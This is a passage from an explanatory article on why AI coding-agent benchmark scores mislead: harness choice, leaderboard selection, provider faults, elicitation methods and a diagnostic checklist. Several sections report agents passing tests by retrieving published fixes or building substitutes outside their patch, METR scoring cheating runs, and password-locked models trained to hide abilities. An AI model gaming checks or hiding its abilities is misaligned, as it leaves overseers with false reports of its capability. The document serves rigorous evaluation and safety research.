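| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% ± 2.2 | 78.2% ± 2.4 | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% ± 2.0 | 80.4% ± 2.3 | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% ± 2.5 | 74.6% ± 2.4 | +4.3 |
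| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% ± 2.9 | 70.3% ± 2.9 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% ± 2.7 | 66.1% ± 2.7 | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% ± 2.7 | 74.4% ± 2.6 | −8.1 |

The margin of error on the gap between two scores is larger than the margin on either score. For GPT-5.5 it is √(2.2² + 2.4²), or about 3.3 points. If the margins are 95% intervals, the gaps for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Pro are larger than chance would usually produce, and the gaps for the other three models are not.

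The choice of harness can change which of two models scores higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 4.4 points higher than its predecessor in Google's own harness but 4.1 points lower in Terminus 2.

Even the gaps that exceed chance don't isolate a harness's effect on a model, because the runs in a pair may also differ in effort setting, and a company has probably spent more time tuning its harness for its own models than the benchmark's maintainers have spent tuning theirs. Snorkel AI's later copy of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 board also lists Gemini 3.1 Pro almost 5 points lower in both harnesses. The gap between the harnesses is still near zero, but whatever lowered the scores would distort a comparison between an old score and a new one.

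The date of a result matters because harnesses keep changing. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular harnesses get more than two new versions a day. These changes may affect scores less than their pace suggests, since in the same research 35 successive versions of one harness brought no significant gain with a fixed model, although token use nearly doubled.

The Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard lists only one harness per model. Claude models run in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex and Gemini models in mini-SWE-agent, so readers can't separate the model's effect on the score from the harness's. Token use also differs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 61.8% with 19.4 billion tokens and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% with 1.5 billion, so a token limit could easily reverse their order.

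Listing only each model's best result, as Epoch AI does in its Terminal-Bench ranking, also favors models with more submissions. Suppose every submission for a model has the same expected score, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of five submissions will then average about 2.3 points above that expected score, while a single submission has no upward bias.

Some leaderboard entries measure more than one model. R&D World reports that Fable 5 refused 20.9% of its trials for safety reasons and that Claude Opus 4.8 then took over. Anthropic measured 84.3% for Fable 5 and 88.0% for Mythos 5, another of its models with the same parameters. The refusals probably explain much of this difference, and they are weak evidence about programming ability.

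### Tables in launch announcements

Companies usually compare a new model with its rivals in a table, but often haven't run the rivals themselves. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, traced the figures in four announcements from one week in September. Google and Meta said they had taken some competitors' scores from public leaderboards or from the other companies. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra repeated four Terminal-Bench scores from Anthropic's announcement.

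Marie does not object to reusing scores when the setups match, but the new model may get the newest harness, the highest reasoning setting and extensive tuning, while its rivals appear with older or less favourable results. On AutomationBench, an agent benchmark, Anthropic's table lists Claude Opus 5 at 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 19.6%, while Meta's lists them at 50.3% and 46.7%. Both tables rank Claude Opus 5 higher, but comparing one model's score from one table with the other's score from the other table would be misleading.

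### Why outside reruns differ from developers' figures

Epoch AI reruns many benchmarks and sometimes gets quite different results from the developers. In one early case, it measured 55% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, while the reported score was 65%. Epoch averaged 16 runs, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It suspected the evaluation settings but could not identify the cause, because evaluators often do not report their prompt and temperature.

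Epoch AI has since described the main sources of such gaps. Changing the harness alone made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. The interface through which an evaluator's software reaches the model also affects scores. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. MiniMax reports a 23-point gain from its own interface on tau-bench, a test of agents that deal with simulated users. Both companies are recommending their own interfaces, so an independent check would be useful.

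Prompts and temperatures mattered less in Epoch's tests. The open model gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond across settings, a difference that could be due to chance because the test has only 198 questions.

Epoch AI's newest SWE-bench Verified results use a setup it rebuilt in February 2026, with upgrades to the harness, environments and token limits. It then retested important models and reports that their performance improved significantly, so its earlier scores for those models were too low. Because it changed several things at once, the rise can't be attributed to any one of them.

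Epoch's scores still differed from the developers' figures. GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch's rerun and 76.3% in OpenAI's own test, according to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog summary of Epoch's announcement. gu-log attributes the whole gap to the harness, which goes beyond the evidence. But the 16 tasks that Epoch leaves out cannot be the main reason. They could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and leaving them out of another leaderboard's results would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points.

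Some outside evaluators don't try to match the developers' setups. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, runs every model in Terminus 2 for its dashboard, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. A model can therefore score lower there than in its launch announcement without either party having made a mistake.

### The same model from different companies

Anyone can download an open model, and many providers offer access to the same one. Epoch tested several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and kept everything else constant. Every model's score differed between providers, and Epoch considers the choice of provider the largest source of variation in evaluation results.

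Some providers rejected requests because too many arrived at once. Some returned empty or cut-off answers before the model had reached its output cap, and others enforced a lower cap than they advertised. In one case, the requested reasoning effort never reached Amazon's service, so gpt-oss performed the same at its low, medium and high settings.

For this test, Epoch counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries. Epoch normally repeats requests until hardly any errors remain, so this test shows larger differences than its usual method would. Evaluators who don't repeat requests this way count the provider's errors as wrong answers by the model.

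An agent makes many requests per task, so rare errors can add up. If each request has a 1% chance of an error that ends the run, an agent that makes 50 requests has a 39% chance of hitting one. Most harnesses retry failed requests, which lowers the risk, but an incomplete answer that arrives without an error message may not trigger a retry.

Epoch found more problems with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3. Outside evaluators want to test a model as soon as it comes out, which is when providers' software is most likely to have faults. The first independent scores for an open model may therefore be too low, even if later ones are accurate.

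Providers can also differ without making any mistake. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that they offer the same models with different context windows, interfaces and speeds. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) found that changing the software that runs the model accounted for a standard deviation of about 2.7 points in scores. The standard deviation rose to about 4.4 points when sampling noise and each program's default settings also varied.

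These problems mostly affect open models. Evaluators with a private benchmark may avoid the developer's own service because they fear exposing their tasks, and instead use a provider that promises not to keep the data. *How far behind are open models* points out that this could make open models seem further behind closed ones than they are.

### Passes that came from finding the published fix

Reruns and logs have also exposed scores that were too high. Each SWE-bench task comes from a problem that the project's developers have already solved, so the official fix is usually public. An agent may be able to look up the fix if it has internet access or a copy of the project that includes later commits.

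*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, describes tests at Cursor, a company that sells a coding product and trains its own model, Composer. A separate agent read the records of 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, without knowing which had passed. It concluded that Opus had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out in 63% of the successful runs. Cursor then removed the projects' history, blocked internet access except for installing packages, and reran both SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual.

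| Model and benchmark | Standard setup | Restricted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

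On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 had the second-highest score of these five models in the standard setup and the lowest in the restricted one. The older Opus 4.6's score barely dropped on either benchmark. Jain concludes that newer models retrieve fixes far more often, although the GPT models did not show the same increase.

Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI for programmers, and Jain says it prefers evaluations built from private code, such as its own benchmark. It therefore has some interest in casting doubt on public benchmarks. But the results were also unfavorable to Cursor, whose own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro.

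Opus may have been able to solve many of the tasks behind the 63% without retrieving a fix. In the standard setup, it passed with a retrieved fix on about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), but its pass rate fell only 14 points when access was restricted. If the restriction affected only these tasks, Opus could solve about three-quarters of them without the fix. Dan and colleagues found something similar while preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2. A leading model had copied published solutions on 351 tasks, and it still passed 237 of them, about two-thirds, after the team blocked access to GitHub, which hosts the projects.

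Even the drop of 14 points may partly reflect other causes. Auditors found overly strict tests in SWE-bench Pro, which a copied fix passes but an agent's own correct repair may fail. Some of Opus's new failures could come from these tests. The restriction also stops agents from reading documentation online, which is a normal part of programming.

How often agents look up fixes varies widely. Jain notes that they did so more often when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping, and that Cursor's copies of the projects predated a correction that removes later history. When Dan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 open network access, only 32 of its 642 runs contacted code-hosting sites.

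By contrast, in Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network access except to the model. If they had kept the runs, their comparison of harnesses would have partly measured how easily an agent could find the fix with each harness.

*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Zheng, Shang and colleagues, 2026), another repaired version of the benchmark, blocks sites that host code, hides files related to the tests and revises 102 tasks. Its main result, as reported by Dan and colleagues, is that with the leaks closed, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Random variation between runs should produce roughly equal numbers of changes each way, so chance cannot explain this imbalance. If the comparison covered all 731 tasks, the net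 loss would be about 23 percentage points.

A leak can also make a smaller model look exceptional. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a model with 40 billion parameters, beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench in an evaluation that left the projects' later history in place. An outside developer discovered the mistake.

Blocking internet access does not prevent every undeserved pass. In a few runs by Dan and colleagues, agents that could not download a component made a substitute for it outside their patch. The code passed in the agent's container but failed when the grader applied the patch to a clean copy.

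### When a correction moves the score away from the truth

Blocking the network can itself cause failures. Some projects' tests need a web service, so Liu and Han dropped eight tasks, and Epoch excludes several for similar reasons. Dan and colleagues block the network while the agent works but reopen it for grading, because 32 tasks download files at that stage. Blocking it throughout would justifiably lower the score by keeping the agent offline while it works, but would also lower it unfairly by making those downloads fail.

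Correcting only one of two faults can make a score less accurate. Suppose a model can solve half the tasks (a = 0.5), the setup makes it fail 20% of those (e = 0.2), and retrieved fixes let it pass 30% of the rest (f = 0.3). The earlier formula, p = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)f, then gives a measured score of 55%, when the model can solve 50%. Correcting only the setup failures raises the score to 65%, and removing only the passes from retrieved fixes lowers it to 40%.

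| Faults corrected | Score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 55% | +5 |
| Only those that cause failures | 65% | +15 |
| Only the retrieved fixes | 40% | −10 |
| Both | 50% | 0 |

The two errors partly cancel, so either correction alone moves the score further from the true 50%. It therefore helps to publish scores from before and after each correction. Ganhotra proposes a similar condition for trusting a leaderboard, that its maintainers publish their audits and checks for leaks, the unstated requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

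A low score can also be an overestimate. If a model can solve 2% of the tasks, passes 5% of the others undeservedly, and never fails because of the setup, it scores 6.9%, and more than two-thirds of its passes are undeserved. An evaluator who assumed that a low score must be an underestimate and read only the failed runs would miss this.

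## How evaluators test whether a limit is real

Evaluators who look for faults in a setup usually can't tell how many they have missed, because nobody knows the model's true ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by creating models whose ability they knew in advance. They trained the models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password.

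### Password-locked models

The coding experiment used 3,837 APPS and MBPP problems that GPT-4 could solve. Researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters on selected examples. Examples with a password had good solutions, and examples without it had poor solutions from Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. An evaluator who didn't know the password would have measured roughly the smaller model's pass rate.

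Fine-tuning the locked model on correct solutions from GPT-4 brought its pass rate close to the level it reached with the password, and 512 examples were not much better than four. Four examples are far too few to teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning must have revealed an ability that was already there. Recovering hidden knowledge of multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

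The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked model on solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, it did better than Llama but stayed below its hidden ability however many examples it received. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model on poor solutions could therefore mistake a score held down by the examples for the model's limit.

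They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns only from whether each one is correct. This recovered most of the coding ability, but only if the locked model's visible answers sometimes passed. A model locked to produce random tokens never wrote a correct program, so the training had no correct solutions to reinforce.

Abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover, because the locked models had learned a simple rule about a password and their training had recently strengthened the hidden behaviour. In a separate test with very small models, those trained to hide an ability from the start needed two to four times as many examples to recover it as those that learned to hide it later. Experiments with password-locked models also can't measure what a model could do with better tools.

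### How METR and the UK AI Security Institute check their setups

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it expects the model to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it first chooses a harness and fixes obvious faults on a small development set. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set and checks for cheating and for runs that needed more tokens.

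METR mostly uses two general harnesses of its own. In ReAct, the model takes an action, reads the result and takes the next one. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step, has the model rate them and carries out the one rated highest. Some people suspected that models would do much better in Claude Code and Codex than in these harnesses, since the developers of those tools have put so much work into them.

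METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5's results in Codex and Triframe. METR resampled the results at random many times to see how much chance could have changed them. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

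METR also read runs on tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own harnesses. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. These corrections helped only the commercial harnesses, which makes the finding that they had no advantage over METR's more convincing. Opus may still have been improving in Claude Code when it reached the limit of 8 million tokens, but raising the limit to 32 million barely changed the result.

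This does not prove the harnesses are equivalent. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user, and METR thinks that telling agents not to give up early might improve their results moderately. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may be better suited to Codex.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied token limits more systematically. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran six models on 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and 86 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Raising the budget from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, and raising it from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench.

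These gains are easier to compare as points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the score rises from y₁ to y₂ when the budget rises from t₁ to t₂, the rate is

g = (y₂ − y₁) / log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

This gives a rate of about 1 point for SWE-Bench Pro and 9 for Terminal-Bench. The gain on Terminal-Bench was small mainly because the budget rose by only about a third. McFadyen and colleagues treat a rate below 1 point at the highest budget as a plateau, and none of the six models had plateaued on Terminal-Bench.

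A plateau in scores also shows a limit only for the setup that produced it. McFadyen and colleagues let the models revise their work and submit again. Even when the models didn't learn whether an answer was right, this raised the share of tasks with a correct submission by 12.7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro and 8.4 on Terminal-Bench. Once the models had a correct answer on SWE-Bench Pro, they tended to keep it, so a user who took the last submission would have got the same benefit. An evaluator who allowed only one submission could have raised the token limit until scores stopped rising and still missed most of this gain.

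Some failures don't reflect a limit of the model. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examines 6,390 runs by agents based on nine models on cybersecurity tasks. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although they were instructed to use one every turn.

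### A diagnostic procedure

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) turned known benchmark faults into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means that agents with the intended ability can solve the task and agents without it can't. Outcome validity means that the grader passes all attempts that solved the task and no others. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven and flaws in outcome validity in seven.

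The following procedure covers both kinds of flaw, as well as the harness, the limits and chance. It starts with the easiest checks because they can make later ones unnecessary.

1. Grade the reference solution and an empty answer. If the reference solution fails, a model's failure says nothing about its ability, and if an empty answer passes, neither does its success. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in tau-bench, as Zhu and colleagues found, because some of the requests were impossible and doing nothing counted as the right response.
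2. Rerun the model with nothing changed. This shows how many results are due to chance and provides a baseline for the other steps. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.
3. Raise the limits on tokens, steps, time and memory until scores stop moving. A run that ends at a limit doesn't show what the model would have done next.
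4. Vary the wording and answer format without adding information. If the model then succeeds, it had the necessary programming ability, and the original prompt or the extraction of the answer was the obstacle.
5. Try a second harness. All prompts in the first harness share its tools and its way of managing context, so changing the prompt can't reveal every fault in them.
6. Read failed runs and assign causes. The previous steps find only faults that someone thought to test. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, suggest sampling runs that stopped near a limit, runs with tool errors and tasks with mixed results. They also recommend reading unusually short successes, which may reveal a shortcut.
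7. Have a person solve the task from the same text. If a sound human solution fails too, the description or the tests are at fault. Anthropic mentions METR tasks that told agents to reach a certain score when the grader required a higher one. Agents that followed the instructions failed, and a different harness would not have helped.
8. Sample many times on the tasks that remain. This can reveal rare successes, and a long series of failures limits how high the chance of success can plausibly be. For the best models, Anthropic considers no passes in 100 attempts more likely to indicate a broken task than an inability, so such a result is also a reason to repeat the first and seventh steps.
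9. Fine-tune the model on a few good solutions to other tasks. This can reveal an ability that no tested prompt brings out, including one that the model is hiding. It requires access to the model's parameters or to a fine-tuning service.

A person's failure in the seventh step is harder to interpret than a success, because they may have lacked time, familiarity with the project or a tool that the agent had. *Position*, a review of 115 human baselines in AI evaluations, found that the methods were often neither rigorous nor well documented. At a minimum, evaluators need to record who attempted the task, how long they had and what they could use.

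Several faults can occur together, and fixing them one at a time may not reveal any of them. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, then 95% after the grading and tasks were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive harness. If a task has both a faulty grader and a tight token limit, raising the limit alone will appear to have no effect. When single changes fail, evaluators can try them all together and then remove them one by one.

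### An invented example with 40 passes

Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 code-repair tasks, and the evaluators count a task as solvable in a given setup if the model passes at least two of five runs. McFadyen and colleagues use the same threshold to exclude lucky single successes. The evaluators in this example attribute a success to a change in the setup only if the model reaches the threshold with the change and misses it in five new runs without it.

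| Step | Result | Failures left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 40 tasks pass | 60 |
| Reference solutions and empty answers | The reference solution fails on 4 of the failed tasks, and an empty answer passes 3 of the passed ones | 56 |
| Four reruns | The model can solve 10 of the failed tasks without any change | 46 |
| Higher limits | The model can solve 8 more with the change, and 1 more in the new runs without it | 37 |
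| Reworded prompts | The model can solve 3 more | 34 |
| Second harness | The model can solve 5 more | 29 |
| Reading failed runs | On 2 tasks, the model stops to ask a question, and it can solve both once the prompt says that nobody will answer | 27 |
| A person attempts the tasks | On 5 tasks, a sound human solution fails the tests | 22 |
| 50 attempts per task | The model writes at least one correct program for 3 tasks | 19 |
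| Fine-tuning on a few solutions | The model can solve 2 more | 17 |

Of the 60 failures, 18 were due to the limits, prompt or harness, 11 to chance and 9 to faulty tasks. For another 17, the evaluators have found no sign that the model has the ability. Its chance of success on each is probably below 6% per attempt in the setup they used for the 50 attempts. The other 5 failures are borderline, because the model succeeded only rarely or only after fine-tuning.

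Evaluators also have to rerun the tasks that the model passed, because some passes may be due to chance. Suppose the model never repeats 4 of its 37 valid passes. Excluding the 12 tasks with faulty tests or environments leaves 88. The model can solve 44 of these (50%) in the original setup, which are the 33 confirmed passes and the 11 tasks that it had failed by chance. Adding the 18 tasks that it can solve after a change to the setup gives 62 (70%).

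The 70% is probably too high, because the evaluators gave the model several chances at the difficult tasks. If the model has a 10% chance of passing a task on each run, it will pass at least twice in five runs about 8% of the time. With four changes and five runs each, it will do this under at least one change about 29% of the time. The new runs without the change don't remove this bias, since the model will usually fail them when its chance of passing is so low.

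The order of the steps also affects the counts. If either higher limits or a second harness alone would have let the model solve a task, the evaluators count it under higher limits because they tried those first. The table therefore shows one change that worked for each task, though other faults may also have affected it.

To get a fair estimate, evaluators should combine the useful changes into one setup and run it on new tasks. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK and the United States, recommends splitting the tasks before the search for useful changes begins. It suggests starting with 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning the setup and 20–30% for the final score. It calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

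A 100-task benchmark is small for such a split. With 25 final tasks and a true pass rate of 70%, the score has a standard deviation of up to about 9 points. The network acknowledges its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of tasks in each set matters more.

### Errors in assigning causes

The sixth step is hard to do by hand when an evaluation produces thousands of long runs. Simple searches work for standard messages such as "command not found", but they can miss failures that models describe in their own words. Dubois and colleagues searched cybersecurity runs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find refusals. They found a few, but a manual check showed that the search had missed others.

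Language models can recognise more varied wording, but their labels often differ from people's. In OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro, the fault categories overlapped in 74% of cases. The engineers most often chose weak tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the review with AI agents found this fault in 4.1%. A breakdown of failures by cause can therefore change considerably with the reviewer, but these differences are not error rates, because the engineers may have been wrong too.

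Even a fairly accurate labeller can produce many false alarms when few tasks are faulty. The two judges in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* flagged 89% of overly strict tasks and 4% of fair ones. If 100 of 1,000 tasks were too strict, judges with those rates would flag 89 of them along with 36 fair tasks, so 29% of the flags would be wrong. If half of the tasks were too strict, only about 4% of the flags would be wrong. The share of wrong flags on one benchmark therefore can't be assumed to hold on another, where overly strict tasks may be more or less common.

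The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing a model's labels with human labels on a representative sample. The sample has to include runs that the model did not flag, since checking only flagged runs can't reveal what it missed. It also has to be large enough to estimate the rate of agreement precisely. If people agree with 45 of 50 labels, the true rate could plausibly range from 78% to 97%.

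A label can describe a failed run accurately without identifying why it failed. For example, a run may have reached the token limit but would have failed anyway, as happened with many of the cut-off responses in OpenCode. Evaluators can read the runs to find a likely cause, then rerun the task without the suspected fault to test whether it caused the failure.

### Why underestimates matter in safety decisions

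OpenAI uses evaluation results to make decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks from its models. Suppose a company plans to add safeguards once a model can solve half of the tasks in a benchmark. The model in the invented example first scored 40%, which is below this threshold, although it could probably solve well over half of the fair tasks in a better setup. The company might then release it without the safeguards, and users could later discover the ability that the evaluation missed.

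The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance by the same amount as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The institute's checklist for researchers includes establishing a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing glaring failures and reporting changes that didn't help. Reporting negative results spares others from repeating the same experiments and shows how hard the evaluators tried.

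The right amount of elicitation depends on who might use the model. METR (2024) recommends at least basic fine-tuning in evaluations of dangerous abilities, because someone could steal a model and train it further, or its developer could release the parameters. The two tasks that the invented model solved only after fine-tuning would count in such an evaluation. They would matter less to a company choosing a coding tool that it can't fine-tune.

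Overestimates also cause problems, such as unnecessary restrictions and delays. Evaluators looking for hidden ability can overestimate a model if they repair failures but don't check passes for cheating. According to the technology news site eWEEK (2026), METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and at more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

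Outside evaluators may also have to rely on what a developer tells them. METR based its judgement that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a low risk partly on its own tests and partly on OpenAI's statements, including some about elicitation. If OpenAI had overlooked a better setup, METR might not have been able to find it.

### When to stop looking for a better setup

Evaluators could keep trying new prompts and harnesses forever, so they need a stopping rule. METR's 2024 guidelines propose one based on how easily a failure can be fixed. "Spurious" failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task, such as correcting a prompt that accidentally cuts off the instructions. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that could cause mistakes on other tasks. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens,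 but telling it to check less could make it miss errors elsewhere.

Evaluators start with a development set, where they must fix every spurious failure and address all the major types of failure before moving on. If new types keep appearing, they only need to address the five most important causes. They then run the test set, where they still fix spurious failures but leave real ones as failures. Someone else can use the records to check that every remaining failure has an explanation that fits these rules.

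METR chose the number five by judgement. It described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. Still, the rule limits the work and makes it harder for evaluators to stop as soon as they like the score. Evaluators can strengthen it by setting the experiments and the budget before they see any results.

Another reason to stop is that each unsuccessful round of changes makes an artefact less likely. In the earlier calculation, where a round would fix 80% of artefacts, one unsuccessful round lowered the probability of an artefact from 50% to about 17%. A second would lower it to about 4%, but only if that round would fix 80% of the artefacts that survived the first. Evaluators would learn much less from trying ten more versions of a prompt that has already failed.

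The 80% is an assumption, but evaluators can test it by applying their whole procedure to a password-locked model, as METR suggests. Suppose the model solves 10% of the tasks without its password and 60% with it. If evaluators who don't know the password raise its score to 50%, they have recovered 80% of the hidden difference. If they recover only 20%, a low score from the same procedure on another model is weak evidence of a real limit. A high recovery rate is less conclusive, because an ability hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than one that a model fails to show for other reasons.

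METR wants evaluators to finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to improve it that much. If that team succeeds with modest effort, the first team stopped too early.
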